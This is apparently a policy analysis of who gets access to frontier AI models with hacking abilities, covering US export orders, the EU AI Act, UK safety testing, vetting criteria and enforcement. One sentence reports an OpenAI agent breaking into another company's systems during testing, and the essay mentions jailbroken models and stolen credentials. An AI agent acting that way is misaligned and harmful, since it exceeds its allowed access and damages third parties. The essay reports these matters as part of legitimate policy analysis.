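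Supporters of the order reply on national-security grounds that the government was restricting what a tool can do, regardless of any ideas it might express. Sacks compared the jailbroken model to a working cyber weapon. The Mayer Brown lawyers, who doubt much of the order's legal basis, accept that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual support to the fear about foreign military intelligence. Supporters also argue that a new rule can take months, during which an attacker could do a lot of damage with a jailbroken model. In the Pentagon case, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim.

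The reply works better for a narrow order than for the one Lutnick issued. A ban on giving foreign users working attack code would restrict little ordinary speech, but Lutnick's order also stopped people from using Fable 5 to draft a letter. Judge Lin's findings about the Pentagon and Hegseth's public celebration of the export order make it plausible that the administration was singling out Anthropic. But less than two weeks after the order, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so hostility to Anthropic cannot fully explain the government's actions.

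### The European Commission's power

The EU's power comes from the AI Act, a published law that applies to every developer. The Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, for example to investigate "systemic risks", large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU. Article 93 then lets it ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

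These measures are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must normally hear the company first, and it can accept binding commitments instead of restricting the model. Anthropic got no comparable procedure in June. The company has said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The EU's procedure is closer to that, but it is also likely to be slower in an emergency.

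Article 93 concerns supply to the EU market, so a user's nationality is irrelevant. If a model were withdrawn, a French engineer and an American engineer in the same Paris office would both lose access, and both could use it again in New York. The power to "restrict" supply might allow measures short of withdrawal, such as limiting a model to vetted businesses, but the article does not provide for a list of approved recipients.

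### Choosing recipients or stopping supply

| Power | Whose access it can stop | Can officials choose the recipients? |
|---|---|---|
| US export control | Foreign nationals anywhere and users abroad; in June 2026, in practice, everyone | Yes, by licensing or exempting named organisations |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | No |
| Article 93 of the AI Act | Users in the EU | Not by name; it could possibly limit a model to certain kinds of user |
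| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody's, since section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing | Yes, jointly with a developer that volunteers |

None of the powers in the table lets a government force a developer to supply a model, so officials who want a particular organisation to have one need the developer's consent. Lutnick could use export law to allow Anthropic to serve the organisations in his annex, but not to make it accept a rural hospital as a customer. Article 93 likewise gave the Commission no power to restore European companies' access to Mythos 5 in June.

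In practice, the government can also use these powers as threats. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward if the framework was voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers had now seen that his bureau could restrict a model if they ignored the voluntary route. A developer deciding whether to let officials help choose its partners has to consider the risk of another letter, even though the legal basis for the last one was doubtful.

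Some members of Congress want a clearer power to shut down AI models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July after an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A shutdown power could replace improvised uses of export law in an emergency, but it would not by itself determine which organisations should have a model that is dangerous for the public but useful to defenders.

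## Which foreign governments get access, and on whose terms?

The June export order applied to every foreign national, including officials of allied governments that were testing Anthropic's models or negotiating to use them. These governments want different things. One may want to test a model before release to learn what attackers may soon be able to do. Another may want to find and fix flaws in its own systems, which takes longer and usually requires a version with fewer safeguards. A government may also want developers to give its companies access, since private firms run many of the banks and power grids that an attacker would target.

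In 2026 Britain regularly tested models before release. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained a model after months of negotiation. Organisations in more than 15 countries joined Project Glasswing in June. All of them needed the developer's consent, and by the autumn they often needed the US government's too.

### Britain's early testing

Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, and the leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had already acted on the findings, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*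 (2026).

By August the British government feared losing this position. The Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what would happen if Britain lost access to the newest models. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* summarises that reporting in Russian.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A British government source told the Financial Times that national-security officials feared it was the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but had no confirmation.

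Anthropic had not singled out AISI. Its announcement said that only a set of US organisations had the model and that the company was working with the US government to add more partners in the US and abroad. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, made the same point in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee.

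### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An anonymous senior US official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The aim was to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

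AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September, which is hard to reconcile with such a uniform policy. US officials may have finished their own tests of Astra first, since the government was among its early testers. The policy may also have been newer or less consistent than the official claimed.

The request concerned only who tested first, but the order can determine whether the second tester has any time. Suppose US officials took the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, and the developer launched the model on day 32. AISI would have one day to test, and the developer would have no time to act on the findings before launch.

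The official's reason also doesn't fit the length of the wait. At the rate in the earlier illustration, 85% of the flaws would remain after a 30-day review, and securing US systems would take many months.

The risk of leaks is a better reason for the US to go first, since US officials have no authority over AISI's staff. But a team of testers poses a much smaller risk than the 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June. Delaying AISI's access also disadvantages Americans, who can read AISI's published results but not the results of their own government's classified benchmark.

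### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. LBC repeated the story in *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* and said the change followed lobbying by Narayan. A British official had confirmed the request, but the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment on the reversal, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker.

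LBC calls the request a ban and says it led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The second claim is plausible, because the US official said the policy covered every new frontier model and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government. But Anthropic may have held the model back without being asked, since the June order had shown what could happen if it moved too fast.

If the Telegraph is right, developers can again give AISI early access, but they are not required to, and the White House could repeat its request at any time. The reported change covers only safety testing, so it would not help a British water company that wants to use Mythos 5.1 for its own defence.

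### ENISA's five months of negotiation

Most European governments had less access to begin with. In April, Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos Preview. Only Germany's agency, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Its head, Claudia Plattner, considered it a question of national and European sovereignty whether such powerful tools would ever reach the open market. Daniel Privitera, who founded the Berlin non-profit KIRA, said Europe had no plan for securing access to the most capable models.

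The European Commission lobbied Anthropic, and in late May the company offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, whose members may use the model only for defence. The two sides had not agreed on terms, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* and reports in other outlets described the offer as if ENISA already had the model.

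One unsettled question was what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos, according to the Lithuanian news site Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*. Any hosted model raises this question. If ENISA used Mythos to scan an EU institution's software, it would have to send the code to servers it doesn't control, and Anthropic's 30-day usage records could then reveal unpatched flaws in European government systems.

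The US export order of 12 June complicated the talks. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that ENISA was cut off while some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, kept Mythos Preview. ENISA probably lost only the prospect of access, since the talks were still under way when the order came, according to a later Bloomberg article.

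On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by Business Standard, adds that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, released nine days earlier. ENISA had waited three months for a model that Anthropic had already replaced. If a head start lasts four months to a year, as the evidence on rival models suggests, the wait used up between a quarter and three-quarters of it.

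The table compares what AISI and ENISA received.

| Model and launch date | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Published its test results within a week | Received an offer in late May, without agreed terms |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Had Fable 5 before release, according to a minister | Had Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |
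| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Tested it before release | Was testing it by 11 September |

The entry on ENISA and Astra comes from BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI launched their models two days apart, but both European bodies got only OpenAI's. Anthropic had more reason to be cautious because Commerce had used export controls against it but not against OpenAI. ENISA may also have been testing the ordinary version of Astra, which OpenAI was about to offer to paying customers anyway.

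The Commission has been able to evaluate models itself under the AI Act since August, but it probably can't use this power on Mythos 5.1. The Act governs models on the EU market, and a model offered only to American organisations is probably not on it. Withholding a model from European users may therefore also prevent European regulators from evaluating it.

### Companies and governments elsewhere

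Much less is public about other countries. Anthropic did not name the organisations it added to Glasswing in June or their countries. It said that most of them provided critical infrastructure to many other countries, and that it planned to extend the programme much further geographically.

Bloomberg reported that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved even after Commerce lifted its export controls at the end of June. A foreign partner could therefore be left with the older Mythos Preview while American partners moved on to Mythos 5 and then 5.1, so admission to Glasswing was worth less to foreign companies than to American ones.

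Some governments may learn about the models indirectly. Since December 2025 AISI has coordinated an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The network's ten members include Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, the EU and the US, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). It works on the science of testing and doesn't appear to give members access to any models. Members can still benefit from what AISI learns and publishes, so they too probably lose something when a developer withholds a model from AISI.

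### Restricting models while promoting exports

The same administration that asked developers to hold models back also wants other countries to build on American AI. In 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that proposed exporting American hardware, models, software and standards to every country willing to join an American-led alliance. It also proposed inducing allies to adopt matching export controls, as MeriTalk's *White House Proposes NATO-Style AI Alliance* explains. These controls were meant to keep the technology from adversaries, and the plan did not envisage withholding it from allies.

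In March 2026, the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose export packages that combine chips, models, security tools and applications. The department's announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), quotes William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, as saying that American leadership in AI depends on exporting the technology to allies.

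On 15 November the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen "national champions", including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* reported that the chosen companies could get faster export licences, support for their work abroad and access to federal financing.

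Commerce has since confirmed much of the plan. It selected 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. The Journal's higher number may include companies that belong to a consortium but don't lead one. The government helps the selected consortia market their packages but doesn't guarantee them contracts.

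The two aims can be compatible if officials hold back only the riskiest functions. A foreign bank could buy Fable with its safeguards on and hire an American security firm to do the work that needs Mythos. Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, for example, were launch partners in Glasswing and now lead export consortia. The bank would be better protected, but it would have to reveal its security weaknesses to a foreign company and depend on that company staying in the programme.

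The June export order is harder to reconcile with promoting exports, because it also stopped ordinary sales of Fable 5. A government that builds its services on an American model now has to consider that it could lose access in an evening. After the order, the Commission warned that security was a shared concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika.

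The Commerce Department took the same mixed approach to chips in November. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the agency sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved entities. A few days after the rule took effect, the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced an agreement to export chips worth tens of billions of dollars to Qatar.

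In the five countries, companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This serves both American aims, since Malaysia gets American AI and an American company keeps control of the chips. But Malaysia then buys access to the infrastructure instead of owning it.

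### Do excluded states turn to other models?

Restricting access could push other states towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which nobody could later withdraw. The administration's export programme is meant to get foreign buyers to choose American AI over Chinese products. Chinese companies such as Huawei have been expanding in Europe and Latin America, but this has many possible causes and is not evidence that states turned to China because they could not get Mythos.

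The British and European responses in 2026 also offer little support for the argument. The EU kept negotiating until it got Mythos 5. Britain lobbied Washington and talked about building more of its own technology. In June, four days after the export order, a minister told the Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI companies and hardware. The order can hardly have caused that investment so quickly. Narayan planned to argue in an October speech that Britain should develop more technology itself to have a greater say over AI. That is better evidence of a reaction, though he was calling for British technology, not Chinese.

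Waiting for Mythos 5 may have been quicker for ENISA than switching to an open-weight model. It got access three months after the model's launch. In AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, though the tests did not show when open-weight models would match Mythos. As long as the US delays allies' access by less than that gap, an agency that wants the best tool for finding flaws does better to wait.

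This reasoning applies less to long-term purchases. A ministry choosing a model for its public services for the next ten years may accept a weaker one that is certain to keep working. It could also use an American model and keep a downloaded one in reserve. American companies would lose few sales at first, but the ministry could leave them more easily later.

The November chip rule could also let the US make allies wait longer for its best models. It requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, partly to stop those companies from training advanced models on American chips. If the rule slows Chinese developers down, excluded governments will have weaker alternatives and be less tempted to switch.

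## What should make a company or a government count as responsible?

Executive Order 14409 sets no test for "trusted" partners, and the companies publish only part of their own tests. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that "trusted partner" is a political label used in place of a technical one. The label doesn't specify how much of a model the partner may use, or for how long.

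"Responsible" is ambiguous because people use it to answer four different questions: whether the recipient can protect the model from theft, whether it will use the model well, whether its access protects other people, and whether anyone can hold it to account. An organisation can do well on one question and badly on another. A criminal gang with excellent security would protect the model from theft but use it to commit crimes. A rural hospital means well and many people depend on it, but a competent attacker may be able to steal its passwords easily.

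### Criteria and evidence

The table turns each question into something an outsider can check. Many entries draw on *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes ways to favour defenders when developers hand out AI models with hacking abilities.

| Question | What to check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can the recipient keep the model safe? | It controls who uses the model and has dealt well with past break-ins; no hostile state owns it or supplies its key systems | Outside security audit, certificates such as ISO 27001, incident history, ownership and supplier records |
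| Will it use the model well? | It has a specific purpose, and its past conduct fits that purpose | Written purpose to compare with usage logs, court and regulatory record, references from peers |
| Does its access protect others? | Many people depend on systems that it runs or maintains, and it can repair them | List of systems and their users, record of how fast it has fixed flaws |
| Can anyone hold it to account? | A named person answers for the model's use, outsiders can inspect it, and a court or regulator can penalise it | Contract, licence or statute, inspection reports, past penalties |

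A stated purpose is the easiest evidence of responsibility to fake, since an attacker and a defender can write the same sentence on a form. It becomes useful later if it is specific. A bank that said it would scan its own payment software would have to explain why its logs show the model probing another company's network. If the bank had only promised to "improve cybersecurity", the same logs would not clearly contradict its stated purpose.

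A record of conduct is harder to fake, but it favours older organisations. An audit shows that a firm had sound procedures when the auditor visited, but a determined attacker may still get in.

The question about protecting others also differs from the rest, because it helps decide who should get access first rather than who can be trusted. If many people depend on a water company, that is a reason to give it early access once it has shown that it can handle the model. *Asymmetry by Design* takes roughly this approach. It first sets a baseline, which includes moderate security and no history of malicious behaviour, and then gives priority to the organisations on which the most people depend.

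### Further criteria for governments

A government can lawfully do things that would be crimes for a company, such as intercepting messages and breaking into computers. It can also be very hard to sue. A certificate and a clean criminal record are therefore weak evidence of how a government's agencies would use a model.

A developer can learn more from the law that governs the agency, including whether the agency needs a judge's warrant before it hacks someone and whom it may target. What the law forbids was the practical issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Under such a contract, the law is the only limit on how the agency uses the model.

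Laws need someone to enforce them, and the public can't rely on the press or competitors to expose an agency that works in secret. To count as responsible, an agency should answer to an outside body that can read its usage records and stop a practice. The body's published decisions are the evidence of whether it does this. If it has never ruled against the agency, that may mean the agency behaves perfectly or that nobody looked closely.

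Court judgments and findings by United Nations bodies help show a state's human-rights record. In 2021, for example, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's former system for intercepting communications in bulk had lacked adequate safeguards. The ruling counts against Britain, but it also shows that people there could take the state to court and win.

The last criterion is control over onward sharing. An agency could pass the model's answers, or the flaws it finds, to a sister agency or a foreign partner. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises companies on defence, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, while ENISA belongs to no intelligence service. A defensive unit's promise not to share its findings offers little protection if its parent organisation can order it to hand them over, so a developer should also check the founding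 law and any sharing agreements.

An agency that requests less access to a model should have to prove less. RUSI recommends applying old rules of information security to government access, including time limits and "least privilege", which means giving people only the access their task requires. It asks whether a cyber review needs the 30 days in the executive order, or whether that was just the period the parties could agree on.

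### Does an alliance count?

In July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington was deciding which NATO members could use the most capable cyber models. All NATO members are American allies, so alliance alone could not have determined which ones got access.

Using alliance as a criterion has advantages. Allies have agreements on protecting each other's secrets, and their police and courts cooperate, so an American developer is more likely to get help after a leak in Norway than after one in a country with no such ties. An ally is also less likely to use the model against the United States.

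But an alliance is no evidence that a particular agency changes its passwords or obeys its surveillance law. It also doesn't guarantee access for an agency with a good record. Britain is one of America's closest allies, yet the White House asked developers to hold new models back from UK AISI.

An alliance is best treated as evidence on two of the criteria, accountability and onward sharing, and not as a substitute for an audit. *Asymmetry by Design* uses a narrower test that fits this better. It counts a recipient's ties to adversary states as one factor among several, and looks for those ties in the recipient's locations, owners and suppliers. Any further preference for allies reflects a wish to favour one's own side. A government may reasonably have that wish, but it concerns the interests of the model's supplier, not the recipient's responsibility.

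### Dangerous pathogens

For more than two decades, the US Federal Select Agent Program has regulated which laboratories may hold dangerous "select agents", such as Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax. The health and agriculture departments run it jointly. Unlike the trusted-partner scheme, the program publishes its conditions.

The US regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules, requires a laboratory to register, follow the safety and security rules and name a Responsible Official. The laboratory then nominates each person who needs to handle select agents, and the FBI checks that person's records. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists the grounds for automatic refusal, which include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, and citizenship of a state that the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person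 is a permanent US resident. Approval lasts at most three years. Someone who loses access can appeal within 180 days but stays barred in the meantime.

Applicants to the Federal Select Agent Program can see why they might fail and can contest a refusal, which is more than most AI programmes offer. Few applicants fail. The programme reported 18 refusals in 2024, when it had 8,902 active approvals. Either unsuitable people don't apply or the records check misses them.

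The case of Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, suggests that checks can miss people. He died in 2008, when prosecutors were about to charge him over the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. His guilt remains unproven. *Scientific evidence insufficient against Ivins in anthrax case, says independent review panel* (Physics Today, 2011) reports that a scientific panel found the laboratory evidence insufficient by itself. But a second panel, mostly psychiatrists, concluded that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if investigators had known about it. CBS News reported that he had named his psychiatrist on the forms, but nobody interviewed her.

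The FBI's current checks began after the attacks, but Ivins kept his access to the anthrax strain until November 2007. The Army did not have to reinvestigate its staff periodically until 2009, according to CBS News. A developer that vets a security team only once would be taking the same risk.

The Federal Select Agent Program has also been easier on governments. The FBI assesses every individual, but the only organisations it assesses are non-governmental, according to the programme's *Security Risk Assessments*. Yet some of the worst accidents happened in government laboratories. In 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) exposed more than 80 of its scientists to anthrax that may have been live, and it later emerged that an Army laboratory had shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories, Scientific American reported.

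The CDC also helps to run the programme. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. The programme has since carried out all 11 of the report's recommendations. For example, the CDC and the agriculture department now lead inspections of each other's laboratories. Inspectors can also act only on what they hear about. The programme had counted 10 cases from 2003 to 2015 in which a laboratory failed to inactivate a pathogen completely, and a separate GAO audit, also titled *High-Containment Laboratories*, found 11 more.

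### Early warnings from Microsoft

Microsoft's experience is closer to the AI case, because a company chose the recipients and what it shared was dangerous knowledge of software flaws. Since 2008, Microsoft has used its Active Protections Program to tell security firms about flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that their products can detect attacks from the first day. Members must protect many customers, must not sell attack tools, and must sign a confidentiality agreement.

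In March 2012, attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote-desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch. The researcher who had discovered the flaw recognised his own work in the code. Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking the agreement, but couldn't get the code back.

In July 2025, attackers started exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software just before the company released patches. Microsoft linked some of the attackers to the Chinese state. It investigated whether a security firm that got early details of the flaws had leaked them, though the timing doesn't prove that one did. In August, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to firms in countries that require companies to report flaws to the state, including China. Those firms now get a written description when the patch comes out.

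A firm with good security and good intentions may still have no lawful way to keep a secret from a state that demands it. Chinese rules from 2021, for example, give suppliers of software and hardware 48 hours to report flaws in their products to a ministry. Judging firms by the laws that bind them is fairer than judging them by nationality, since anyone can read the law and a country can change it.

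It needs careful wording, though. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report flaws to public authorities, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. And a state can pressure a firm without a written law, which a developer who only read statutes would miss.

### Countries in three tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Biden administration in its last days in January 2025, would have controlled exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most capable closed models. It sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, faced few limits. China, Russia and about 20 other states could get almost nothing. Every other country faced a cap on chips, which a company could exceed if it met security standards.

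Officials can apply a list of countries quickly, but this one was crude. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the middle group with Switzerland and Singapore. A government in that group could raise its cap by signing an agreement with Washington but had no published checklist for joining the top group.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply. It objected to the burden on American companies and to the damage from giving dozens of countries second-tier status. Because the rule was dropped so early, nobody can tell whether it would have kept chips away from China. The route for companies was its more promising part, because a cloud company in Warsaw could show an auditor its data centre but couldn't change Poland's status under the rule.

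### Published proposals

*Asymmetry by Design* rates defenders on "maturity" (their security and ability to adopt new tools) and "criticality" (how much depends on them). It gives first priority to organisations that score high on both, such as Apple and Cloudflare, and to critical ones with low maturity, such as many infrastructure operators. Security researchers come next, because they can find flaws in widely used software.

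The proposal handles safekeeping and the protection of others well, but it is weaker on how recipients, particularly governments, would use the models. It puts the NSA and Britain's NCSC in the top group for their defensive work. Its criteria include the likelihood of misuse but not warrants or human rights, so the NSA's hacking of foreign networks would hardly affect the agency's rating.

Requiring every recipient to meet the security baseline is in tension with giving priority to critical organisations with low maturity. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes extra support for the weaker organisations. It also describes a scheme in which the holder of a very capable system, such as a government, keeps the system and uses it to run simulated attacks on other organisations' systems for them. A water company could then learn about flaws in its systems without having an account that someone could steal.

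Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, start from the model instead of the recipient. They propose three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Open to anyone, including anonymous users; open weights |
| 2 | Research and development | Registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises |
| 3 | Frontier work | Vetted organisations and purposes only; full logging; no public weights |

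They score a model from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the stakes of the field it works in (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest score decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A coding model that scores 2 on capability but 3 on autonomy goes in Tier 3. Toh and Jain call their main idea proportionate accessibility. The breadth of access, X, runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone) and must not exceed a limit B(C, A, D, S). This limit never rises as capability, autonomy or stakes increase, and never falls as a model demonstrates more safety.

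The principle is sensible, and it suggests that the criteria for recipients should also become stricter as the model becomes more dangerous. Checking a passport might be enough for access to a model with slightly looser filters, while access to a model that can take over a company network should require an audit. But the formula only limits how widely a developer may share a model, and doesn't identify who should get it. If a bank and an intelligence agency both want Mythos 5, the four scores can't distinguish between them, because both are asking for the same Tier 3 system.

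Toh and Jain devote one sentence to this question, saying that Tier 3 access should depend on legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. They name no evidence for any of these criteria, and they leave "organisational responsibility", the term in question, undefined. They acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands.

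Others give more weight to the drawbacks of restricting access. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that limiting access to a small closed group narrows the defensive benefit and makes it depend on one vendor's private decisions. It favours giving access to more verified defenders and monitoring them. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the current restrictions are excessive and that governments neglect the dull work of hardening their systems. Verifying defenders would still require criteria, but both arguments are reasons not to make those criteria stricter than the danger requires.

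### Four recipients

Suppose that four applicants want a hosted model like Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards removed. The ratings below are judgements about typical cases.

| | Keeps it safe | Uses it well | Protects others | Answers for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency with an offensive mission | Usually strong | Doubtful without legal limits | Only if it reports flaws | Mostly in secret |
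| Large bank | Strong | Likely | Its customers and the payment system | Strong |
| Volunteer who maintains widely used software | Weak or unknown | Likely, from public record | Potentially very many people | Weak |
| Allied state's cyber agency | Varies | Likely, if separate from spies | Many, but mostly indirectly | Strong at home, weaker abroad |

An intelligence agency has guarded buildings and vetted staff, but its secrets can still be stolen. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used a tool stolen from the NSA, according to Microsoft. The bigger difficulty is how the agency would use the model. When the model finds a software flaw, the agency can report it to the maintainer to protect the public, or keep it for spying and leave the public exposed. A developer could give access only to the agency's defensive staff, let an outside inspector read the logs, and require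 the agency to report flaws by a fixed date. An agency that refuses all three would not count as responsible in how it uses the model, however good its security.

The large bank is the easiest to approve. Regulators inspect it, it can pay damages, and its logs are easy to check against its stated purpose. But it mostly repairs its own private software, and it can afford other help, so it is clearer that the bank qualifies than that it should get access first.

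**The volunteer** may maintain, alone, code that runs on hundreds of millions of devices. No auditor has checked the security of their laptop, and there is no company to sue. Years of public contributions are good evidence of character but can mislead. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. A contributor known as Jia Tan had put it there after more than two years of helpful work on the project.

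Volunteers are also often absent when others write the rules. Stan reported that open-source developers were largely left out when companies previewed the White House framework. But Anthropic said in June that maintainers of critical open-source software would be among its priorities as it expanded Glasswing. An AI developer can reduce the risk of giving volunteers access by letting them use the model only on their own projects, or by running the scan itself and sending them only the results.

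An allied cyber agency has a defensive purpose and usually answers to a parliament and courts. It often can't repair the systems it is trying to protect, so giving it access helps only if companies act on its advice. An American developer would also struggle to enforce a contract against it. The most useful thing to check is what the agency would share with others, because an agency inside an intelligence service and an independent one can have very different obligations to share with their colleagues, even if they hold the same security certificates.

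### Where the criteria conflict

The bank and the volunteer show the sharpest conflict, between safekeeping and protecting others. In an invented example, the bank has a 0.5% chance of leaking access in a year, and its repairs would protect 20 million people. The volunteer has a 4% chance of a leak and would protect 400 million. Per percentage point of risk, the bank protects 40 million people and the volunteer 100 million. A developer that weighs benefit against risk would therefore choose the volunteer, while one that refuses anyone with more than a 2% chance of a leak would choose the bank.

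Better evidence could correct the 4%, and a scan without direct access could lower it. But how much risk to the public the developer should accept for a given amount of protection is a value judgement that evidence cannot settle. Even Toh and Jain's mathematics requires this judgement, because the access it permits depends on a maximum risk that a regulator has to choose.

The intelligence agency's need for secrecy conflicts with accountability. Inspectors with security clearance can partly solve this by reading logs that the public can't. Whether an agency obeys its own surveillance law is a question of fact, but facts alone can't settle whether breaking into a hostile state's networks is responsible. An American official may consider it a duty, while people who rely on those networks will consider it an attack.

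Deciding whether to release a model to an allied government's agency involves deciding whose safety counts. A US official answers to American voters and so has some reason to protect American hospitals before Norwegian ones. A company that sells its model in both countries has less reason to put American hospitals first, unless its government insists.

Selection also gives the chosen companies a commercial advantage, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Suppose two security firms have equally good audits and records, but one protects ten times as many customers. Choosing the larger firm protects more people this year but makes it harder for the smaller one to catch up. A developer with enough capacity could admit both. If it can admit only one, it has to weigh the extra protection against giving the smaller firm a fair chance.

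## How can different levels of access be enforced?

A developer that gives a bank access to a model but refuses a criminal gang still has to keep the gang out and limit the bank to approved uses. It needs a series of checks, because each one misses some violations.

### From application to removal

Suppose that a security firm with 40 testers applies to use a hosted model without its cyber safeguards.

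The developer first checks that the firm exists and finds out who owns it. Company registers and accreditation bodies can expose a made-up firm or a false name. To check ownership, the developer traces shareholdings up to the people or state that ultimately own the firm. This works only if every company in the chain files honest records, and the owner can still sell the firm soon after approval.

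The firm promises in the contract to test only systems whose owners have agreed, and not to share or resell its access. If the firm breaks these terms, the developer can cut it off and claim damages, but the developer needs other ways to detect the breach. These penalties are a much stronger deterrent for a firm with money and a reputation to lose than for a spy service's front company.

The developer issues credentials, such as passwords, physical security keys and API keys (strings of characters that a program sends with each request). Its servers can check whether a credential is valid and roughly where a request comes from, but not who sent it. If a thief copies a tester's API key, the thief's requests look like they come from the tester's firm. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen business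 credentials, which makes them hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

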